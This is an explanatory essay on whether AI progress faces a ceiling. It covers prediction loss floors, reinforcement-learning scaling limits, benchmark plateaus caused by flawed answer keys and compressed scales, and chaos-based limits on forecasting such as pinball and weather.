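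One of Gwern's examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that understands pronouns perfectly beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Remembering whether someone in a story is alive or dead changes the average loss per character even less, by under a ten-thousandth of a bit. People achieved about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that "the last bits are deepest" because the remaining gap between models and people must contain the models' failures of logic, common sense and understanding of other minds.

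Gwern compared small improvements in a model's loss to small improvements in human decisions. Almost everyone handles everyday actions well, and people differ mostly in rare choices, where one bad decision among millions can put someone in jail. A small average improvement could matter a great deal if it comes from making those rare choices better. *How scaling changes model behavior*, in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly suggests that minor changes in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

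The pronoun example shows that an important skill can have a tiny effect on loss, but not that most of the remaining loss is about important skills. Gwern himself raised the possibility that a model would use its capacity to store ever more literal facts and never learn to reason. The comparison with people also now looks like a weaker test of understanding than it once did. The best open models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested in 2026 were already below 0.7 bits per byte, though the comparison is loose because the texts differ. A model can also gain much of its advantage by remembering names and phrases that no person would, so predicting better than people doesn't show that it reasons as well as they do.

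The blogger nost replied to Gwern and others in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Nost accepted that predicting text perfectly would take a large fraction of all human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly models would gain them. If most of those abilities appear only when loss is very close to the entropy of text, a model might need vastly more computing power to reach them, and the difference in loss might be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

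This is a good objection to inferring ability from loss alone. It also implies that a model could be very close to the floor and still lack most of what people mean by intelligence, so closeness to the floor is weak evidence that progress is nearly over. The post then predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, which later models disproved. But those models are an imperfect test of the argument about loss, because much of their ability came from a different kind of training.

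### Predicting text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model that learns by predicting what people wrote could become smarter than they are, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Its author could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and must factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky did not expect a model to do this for large primes, but a predictor can face a harder problem than the author did. Likewise, a scientist reports an experimental result after seeing it, whereas a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. Predicting someone's mistakes can also require knowing more than they do.

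Several commenters objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than being a human. They argued that the human brain also predicts its inputs, and that predicting everything that reaches a person's eyes would be just as hard in the limit. One proposed comparing tasks only after specifying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to rebut a narrower claim, that training on human text cannot give a system more intelligence than the text displays. Another commenter doubted that real networks, with realistic amounts of data, would ever get close to perfect prediction.

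Skill beyond the human level continues to improve predictions, so the prediction task doesn't impose a ceiling at that level. But we can't infer from this how far a given network will get.

### Randomness for an observer with limited computing power

The page of primes, like chess, is difficult because of the computation it requires. Once the order of each pair is fixed, the factors have zero conditional entropy given the products. But they would be almost as unpredictable as coin flips to a model that cannot factor large numbers. Shannon entropy, the kind used so far, does not measure this difficulty.

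*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of entropy for observers with limited computing power. The definition uses whichever program gives the shortest total description of the data, among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps. The total is the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure the observer can extract. The number of bits needed to encode the data is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much of the data's information looks random to that observer.

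The two kinds of entropy can differ greatly. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. If it expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to efficient programs, such output has entropy close to its full length and almost no structure to learn. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

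They also trained language models to predict cellular automata. In these systems, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. The loss kept falling slowly with rule 54 but didn't improve at all with rule 30.

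In each case the starting row determines the result, so the true floor is zero. Someone who saw only the loss curve for rule 30 would probably conclude that the outcome was pure chance, although a few lines of code can compute it exactly. In a separate experiment with only 8 steps of rule 30, a model did reach the true entropy when predicting forwards, but not when working out the starting row from the final one.

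Loss can even be a misleading guide to how much a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the players might have got there. Both formats contain the same information, as measured by total Shannon entropy. The second led to higher loss but also higher epiplexity, meaning that the model extracted more structure. They report that reordering data can improve performance on unfamiliar tasks even when it makes the training loss worse.

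Time-bounded entropy usually falls as an observer's computing power grows, although there are exceptions. So some of what looks like randomness in the environment may be structure that today's models cannot yet compute. But a well-made pseudorandom sequence would remain unpredictable to any system with a feasible amount of computing power, so limits on computation could set a practical ceiling even where randomness doesn't.

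### Training on reward

A model that only predicts text has to reproduce mistakes as well as good work. nost pointed out that much of the task is working out which abilities the writer lacks, and that simple prompts may therefore bring out only part of what a model can do. On most tasks in a set of language tests, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task.

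Reinforcement learning changes the model's training objective. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If 32 phrasings of an answer are all correct, they can all earn the same reward, so uncertainty about which one a person would have used does not lower the reward. Success is then measured by the reward, such as the share of problems the model solves.

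That measure levels off too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how the share of problems solved, called the pass rate, rises with training. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems for testing, gave the model 16 attempts at each, and fitted the curve

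R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the amount of training compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the limit for unlimited compute. At C_mid the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For instance, suppose R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.61 and B is 2. The pass rate is then 0.455 at C_mid, 0.579 with three times as much compute, and 0.607 with ten times as much. With even more compute, it would level off at 0.61.

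Yet each of these problems determines its answer, so R* is 1, and nothing random prevents a pass rate of 100% except errors in the answer key. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted limit, A, depended on the training recipe. In one case, the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of their final recipe, ScaleRL, suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, much smaller than this increase.

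Larger batches also raised the limit, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, although both changes slowed early progress. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute, and it had a much higher limit.

In a second set of experiments, however, Khatri and colleagues started with the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time. Most of these versions approached a similar limit and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Even undoing the arithmetic fix made little difference to the smaller model. So not every detail changes the limit, and for a good recipe it may mostly reflect the size of the model and how long it can think. Both are still properties of the system and can be changed without new information about the problems.

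The limit is also hard to estimate before a run gets near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only far beyond the end of most training runs. Before then, a formula in which the pass rate rises by a constant amount with each doubling of compute fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. That formula must fail eventually, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but the early data don't show whether the pass rate will level off at 61% or 95%.

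Training on reward does not remove real randomness. A model rewarded for correctly predicting flips of the 90/10 coin will level off at 90% under any training recipe, unless it can observe something about each flip. Its curve might look the same as that of a mathematics model that stopped at 90% because of imprecise arithmetic. One way to distinguish the two cases is to try a better recipe, a larger model or longer attempts with the same information. If any of these raises accuracy above the original plateau, randomness in the task did not cause that plateau.

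## What it means when a benchmark stops rising

Most evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scores often rise quickly for a year or two and then level off. Randomness in the task is only one of four possible causes of such a plateau, and each shows up differently in the data. A plateau therefore doesn't by itself show that useful intelligence has a low ceiling.

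| Cause of the plateau | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| The test is solved | The best scores are close to 100%, and the same systems still differ on harder tests of the same skill. |
| The answer key is wrong | Scores stop below 100%. On many of the questions they "fail", strong systems are confident and agree with one another. |
| The scale compresses differences | Scores bunch together although failure rates differ severalfold. A longer or harder test separates the systems again. |
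| The task is random | Every kind of system stops below 100%. The best ones are about as confident as they are accurate, and only new information helps. |

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can look like randomness in the task, because both make strong systems fail on the same items. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best guessers always call heads, so they all miss the same flips, just as strong systems all miss a question with a wrong key. The two cases differ in how confident the systems are. A good guesser gives heads a 90% chance and is right 90% of the time. If a system is 99% sure of each answer but scores only 90%, either it is overconfident or the key has errors, and someone has to check the key to find out which.

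### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* of a test is the highest score a perfect system could get, given the test's errors and ambiguous questions. Suppose a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, and a system answers a fraction a of the questions correctly. If its own mistakes never happen to match the key's, its score is

S = (1 − e) × a

If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. A system that is truly 90% accurate scores 85.5%, and one that is 98% accurate scores 93.1%. The less accurate system makes five times as many mistakes (10% against 2%), but only about twice as many of its answers are marked wrong (14.5% against 6.9%).

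Dividing the score by 1 − e gives the true accuracy, but near the ceiling, a small uncertainty about e makes the system's failure rate very uncertain. A score of 93.1% means that the system fails on 3% of questions if 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, but on only 1% if 6% are wrong.

### What audits have found

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and for years it was one of the standard tests of language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. The experts looked for unclear questions, wrong answer keys, and questions with no correct answer or more than one. Weighting each subject by its number of questions, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test were faulty.

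Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100, which looks like a plateau at a mediocre level. On the 43 questions without errors, they scored between 86% and 93%. One model rose from 16th place to first, but the new ranking means little because only three questions separated the best and worst of the ten.

Strong models can help find such errors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 69 where all 12 gave the same answer and the key had a different one (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). The key was wrong in 63, and the other six remain unresolved. One question was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. The key's answer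 was that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase also adds to consumption. However, the method would have missed 51 of 85 wrong keys that experts had already corrected.

Harder tests can have more errors, because fewer people can check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects multiple-choice and short-answer questions meant to be extremely difficult. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature, and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, one of the two organizers, later put the error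 rate at 18% after its own check. A perfect system might therefore score between about 70% and somewhat over 80% on those subjects, and a plateau in that range would be weak evidence about biology.

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A model passes a task if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name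 fails.

That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%. On this reading, the six slow months cut failures on sound tasks from 8.7% of the benchmark to 2.7%, more than a threefold improvement. This is probably too generous, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. The score alone doesn't show how much the models had improved, since a faulty answer key can hide progress and memorization can raise scores without it.

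The function name is also a small example of environmental entropy. The task description doesn't determine it, so a model without outside knowledge can only guess. But the information is missing only from the test. A programmer on a real project could ask a colleague what to call the function, or choose a name and tell everyone else.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken. Engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

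The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although nobody could have scored above about 70% if every broken task were impossible. This is partly because some flaws make a task easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. To estimate a noise ceiling from an error rate, an auditor therefore also has to determine whether each error raises or lowers the score.

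Few tests have corrected answer keys, even now. In its latest reviews, Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, passed one benchmark, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Compressed scales

Even with a perfect key, a scale can make large differences in skill look small. Chess is the clearest example. Players' ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should average

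1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

Chess is almost certainly a draw if both sides play perfectly. An engine that draws 98 of 100 games against a perfect player and loses 2 scores 49%, which puts it about 7 Elo points below perfection. An engine that draws 80 and loses 20 is about 70 points below. Cutting losses from 20 per 100 games to 2 therefore gains about 63 points, while another tenfold cut, from 2 to 0.2, gains about 6.

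The same effect changes how much extra computing power appears to help. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling an engine's thinking time adds roughly 50 to 100 Elo points at moderate strength, and less near the top. Suppose that at moderate strength the engine with twice the time wins 30 games against its slower copy, loses 10 and draws 60. It scores 60%, a gain of 70 points. Near the top it might win 6, lose 2 and draw 92, a gain of only 14 points. The Elo gain is five times smaller near the top, even though the engine with more time still wins three games for every one it loses.

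The right scale depends on how bad a loss is. In a tournament, a draw rate of 98% leaves little to gain, and chess results at that level have a ceiling. If each loss were a plane crash, cutting losses from 2% to 0.2% would matter enormously. Engine testers avoid the ceiling by starting games from unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws and make differences in strength visible again.

Percentages can also make a large improvement look small. Going from 99% to 99.9% on a test looks trivial next to going from 50% to 60%, but it raises the chance of completing 100 such steps without a mistake from 37% to 90%, because errors build up over long tasks.

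Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how often tests stop separating the best systems. They call a benchmark *saturated* if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. If the models merely can't be told apart, they call it *stagnated*. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the sampling error of that gap:

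saturation = exp(−(gap / error)²)

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how sampling error is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. With their adjustment, the saturation is about 0.8, which counts as high. With the ordinary sampling error, it is nearly zero. When they used the ordinary error for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

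Akhtar and colleagues also use the best observed score as a stand-in for the true maximum, so five models all stuck at 40% look as saturated as five at 99%. They acknowledge this and note that new kinds of model, such as those that reason at length before answering, have raised scores on stagnant tests before. As with the plateaus in training on reward, such a rise is evidence that randomness did not cause the stagnation.

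### Harder tests kept rising

If models were approaching a general limit, scores on harder tests should level off at about the same time as scores on easier ones. But since 2025, scores on some of the hardest available tests have risen.

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. Benjamin Todd, a writer who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reported that they had reached 94% by September. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) reported that in the same month OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the research-level Tier 4 that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared that tier saturated.

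FrontierMath had a noise ceiling too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Even a perfect system might have stalled at around two thirds, and if nobody had checked the problems, people might have mistaken that plateau for a limit on AI's mathematical ability. A month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

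OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models' scores deserve some caution. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a successor that is harder to game, made up of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so there is no answer key that could contain errors or leak. Someone could still have translated a problem into Lean incorrectly.

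The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. One would expect such a wide gap between leading models on a test that is nowhere near its ceiling.

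Neither result shows how far the ceiling is above human performance. A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would mean that AI always matches the professional, and the index would then stop rising even if the AI's work kept getting better.

### One scale for many tests

Because each test is informative only for a while, measuring progress over many years requires joining tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Suppose some models have taken an easy test and a medium one, and other models have taken the medium one and a hard one. The medium test links the two groups, much as a shared opponent allows one to compare chess players who have never met. The expected score of a model with capability C on a test with difficulty D is

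1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α, the slope, determines how sharply the test separates models near its own level. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a test in place of the opponent. Epoch fixes the scale by setting two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. In November 2026 the two highest scores on the index were 169 and 174. The formula predicts that these models would score 87% and 91% on WeirdML but 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so someone looking only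 at ARC-AGI would conclude that progress had ended.

The index has no maximum, so it avoids the compression that affects percentages. But its formula assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100% on every test. A test with a noise ceiling of 84% breaks this assumption and makes strong models look weaker than they are, unless their other results outweigh the effect.

Epoch AI found that the top score on the index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 156 in February 2026, while progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed. When the index launched, according to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. If that still holds, 14 points a year is nearly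 three doublings a year.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that this was also above the roughly 167 expected from a simple extrapolation of the earlier trend, but cautioned that it was only one data point. Scores for individual models are uncertain by about 3 points either way, and an earlier calculation had put Astra at 166. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against a recent plateau than for an acceleration.

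A single number also hides differences between skills, so the overall index could keep rising after one skill stopped improving. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra led the index with 166, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### Which tasks become tests

Someone who believes in a low ceiling could still object that benchmarks would not reveal it, because people choose tasks that they can grade. FrontierMath requires an answer that a program can check, and Humanity's Last Exam requires a multiple-choice answer or a short phrase. Test writers leave out questions such as which of two business strategies will work, because these have no answer yet. In most of the remaining tasks, the prompt determines the answer, so randomness sets no limit.

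Benchmarks are also selected after they are created, because Epoch prefers ones that are not yet saturated. If every good model scored 60% on a test because the rest was luck, the test would do almost nothing to help the index distinguish between them. The rising index therefore shows that some abilities are still improving, but it doesn't rule out that others have reached a limit.

I think this objection is largely right, though it puts too much weight on randomness. A random task can still be easy to grade if someone can repeat it often enough. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which shuffled cards and changing maps make every run different. Mantell and Stewart reported that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Luck did not prevent this improvement, because better play could overcome most bad luck. Benchmarks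 mainly leave out tasks that take years to grade, happen only once, or have no agreed measure of success. Running a company or negotiating a treaty may have all three problems.

Epoch's index also leaves out some ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index. This shows that the index overstates how useful the models are for such work. But it is not evidence of a ceiling near human level, because people can meet Epoch's standard. To find out how much better than people a model could do on uncertain questions, we need tests that grade predictions of real events, such as ForecastBench.

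## Chaos and the limits of long-range planning

Predictions of real events often fail because the systems behind them are chaotic. A chaotic system may follow exact rules, but any error in our knowledge of its present state grows exponentially. After a time called the *prediction horizon*, a forecast is no better than a guess based on the system's long-run averages. If most of what matters has a short horizon, a plan that relies on detailed forecasts of the distant future will fail, however clever the planner is.

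### The horizon formula

A very simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then at each step doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. Someone who measured the starting number as 0.301 would predict 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632. The error doubles at every step, from 0.001 at the start to 0.032 after five steps. After nine steps it is over one half, so the prediction is worthless.

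Small errors in other chaotic systems grow in the same way on average:

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the initial error and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast it grows. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every day, λ is 0.69 per day, and an initial error of 1% of Δ gives a horizon of 6.6 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds 3.3 days, so a 30-day forecast would need an initial error of about a billionth of Δ. The precision required grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, and Lawrence argued much the same about computation.

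A more intelligent forecaster can reduce the initial error δ₀ by building better instruments or getting more out of the same measurements. It can also use a better model of the system, which adds fewer new errors to the forecast. But the rate λ at which small errors grow is a property of the system, and no forecaster can change it just by thinking.

The formula alone describes diminishing returns, not a ceiling, because T keeps rising as δ₀ approaches zero. A ceiling appears only if something stops δ₀ from shrinking, as in pinball, or if very small errors grow faster than large ones, as they seem to do in the weather.

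### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger works out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction on a flat board and bounces between three disks of radius R = 2 cm. The gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Imagine two parallel paths that reach a disk a tiny distance db apart. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at slightly different angles. If θ is the angle at which the ball strikes, the difference is

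dθ = db / (R cos θ)

Reflection doubles this angle, so the paths leave at 2dθ to each other and are at least 2L dθ apart when they reach the next disk. Since cos θ is at most 1, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

Now suppose the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could strike a disk in the middle while the other missed it.

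In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. With Δ at 2 cm, a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives a horizon of 3.3 bounces. Making the launcher a thousand times more accurate adds 4.3 bounces. A further factor of a thousand, which reduces the error to the width of an atom, adds another 4.3.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, partly because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can set the ball's position and speed. But a pinball is so heavy that the principle alone would allow more. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second, the smallest possible error is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would give a horizon of about 22 bounces. In practice, uneven surfaces and vibrating atoms would probably limit prediction much sooner. The exact limit on precision hardly matters to the argument, though, since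 making the error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Day-to-day weather is usually thought to be predictable up to about two weeks ahead. People often credit this figure to Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who described the butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

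The best-known modern estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They used the European weather centre's model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km across. They ran ten forecasts from each of six dates, with slightly different starting conditions, and measured how quickly the forecasts drifted apart. The starting differences were as large as the errors in current measurements of the atmosphere in one set of runs, and a tenth of that size in another.

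Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between its predicted departures from normal weather and the actual ones is above 0.6. With current errors, the correlation fell to that level after about 10 days, and with errors ten times smaller, it took 13 to 15 days. Even then, the results could be badly wrong by day 15. In early January 2016, northern Europe was unusually cold and most of the United States was near normal, but one of the runs with the smaller errors put the extreme cold in the United States and made northern Europe slightly warmer than normal.

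If errors simply grew exponentially, another tenfold improvement would add several more days. Zhang and colleagues found that it would not. The growth of errors in their runs fitted this equation well:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, and α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. The term β represents errors that spread to larger scales from small, fast processes such as thunderstorms. Because of β, an error grows even if it starts near zero. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth once the forecast is no better than a random day's weather.

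Leaving out that last factor gives a simple expression for the horizon:

T = (1/α) ln[(αΔ + β) / (αδ₀ + β)]

This reduces to the ordinary horizon formula when β is zero, but when β is positive, T stays finite even with perfect measurements. The table uses illustrative values to compare β = 0 with β = 0.0005 per day, setting α to 0.4 per day, Δ to 0.5 and today's initial error to 0.008.

| Initial error | Horizon without β | Horizon with β |
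|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10.3 days | 10.0 days |
| 10 times smaller | 16.1 days | 13.7 days |
| 100 times smaller | 21.9 days | 14.8 days |
| 1,000 times smaller | 27.6 days | 15.0 days |
| Zero | Unlimited | 15.0 days |

The last column shows a ceiling in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues likewise estimated that reducing their smaller errors further would add perhaps only hours or minutes.

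The horizon also depends on the size of the weather system. It is estimated at under 3 days for features smaller than 200 km and under 10 days for features smaller than 1,000 km. Forecasts can still improve a lot within these limits, and the improvement can be very valuable. In 2016, the average error in five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks was smaller than the average error in two-day forecasts had been in 1990.

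All of these figures come from computer models, so their accuracy depends on how well the models represent the growth of errors. Žagar and Szunyogh criticized the estimate partly for model error. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that this concern does not apply to the intrinsic limit, which assumes a perfect model. That is true by definition, but estimating the limit still requires a realistic model. Errors did grow at a similar rate in a pair of simulations with a different, more detailed American model.

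### Thirty-day forecasts in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They then compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, but they improved every forecast and cut the error at ten days by 86% on average.

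For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of later weather. The resulting forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. They argued that if such starting conditions exist, the atmosphere is probably predictable at large scales for at least that long, and that errors from small scales may have little effect on large ones.

The method requires knowing the weather it is supposed to predict, so these were not ordinary forecasts. It is like filming a real pinball for 20 bounces and then searching a simulator for a launch that reproduces the film. Finding one would be interesting, but it wouldn't help anyone aim the next ball. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to identify the right starting conditions in advance. Unlike earlier researchers, they define the limit as the point beyond which adjusting the starting conditions no longer reduces the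 error.

The fitted start might also work by cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. To check this, Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, was given the same starting conditions. Its error fell by 21% at day four, where the improvement was largest, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so less than half of the improvement carried over.

Another objection is that AI weather models may be less chaotic than the real atmosphere. 科技导报 (2025), a Chinese science journal, reported the doubts of Tobias Selz, an atmospheric scientist in Munich who had found that such models miss the effects of very small disturbances. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models and found that they also reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors poorly. If a model lacks the process that is supposed to limit forecasts to two weeks, a long forecast from that model is weak evidence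 against the limit.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained networks on a standard toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals behaved much more like the toy atmosphere itself, including the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Real weather data leave out most small-scale motion, so AI models trained on them learn its average effect on large weather systems but not its rapid growth of errors.

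Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time did so for only 2 days. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and can make a new mistake at each one. Still, it suggests that these models forecast better because they lack the butterfly effect, which also makes them less useful for studying the limits of forecasting.

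In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim partly withdrew their earlier interpretation. They also tried leaving the starting conditions alone and making a small correction to GraphCast itself, again fitted to the later weather. Over ten days, correcting the starting conditions reduced the error by 79%, correcting the model by 76%, and correcting both by 80%. Because the two corrections worked almost equally well on their own, we can't tell from the improvement whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong.

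The researchers then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the new starting conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by only 31%. The researchers now write that they cannot tell where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting begins, and that their 30-day result is therefore less certain evidence of a longer limit. Two weeks remains the best-supported estimate of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather, though nobody has proved it.

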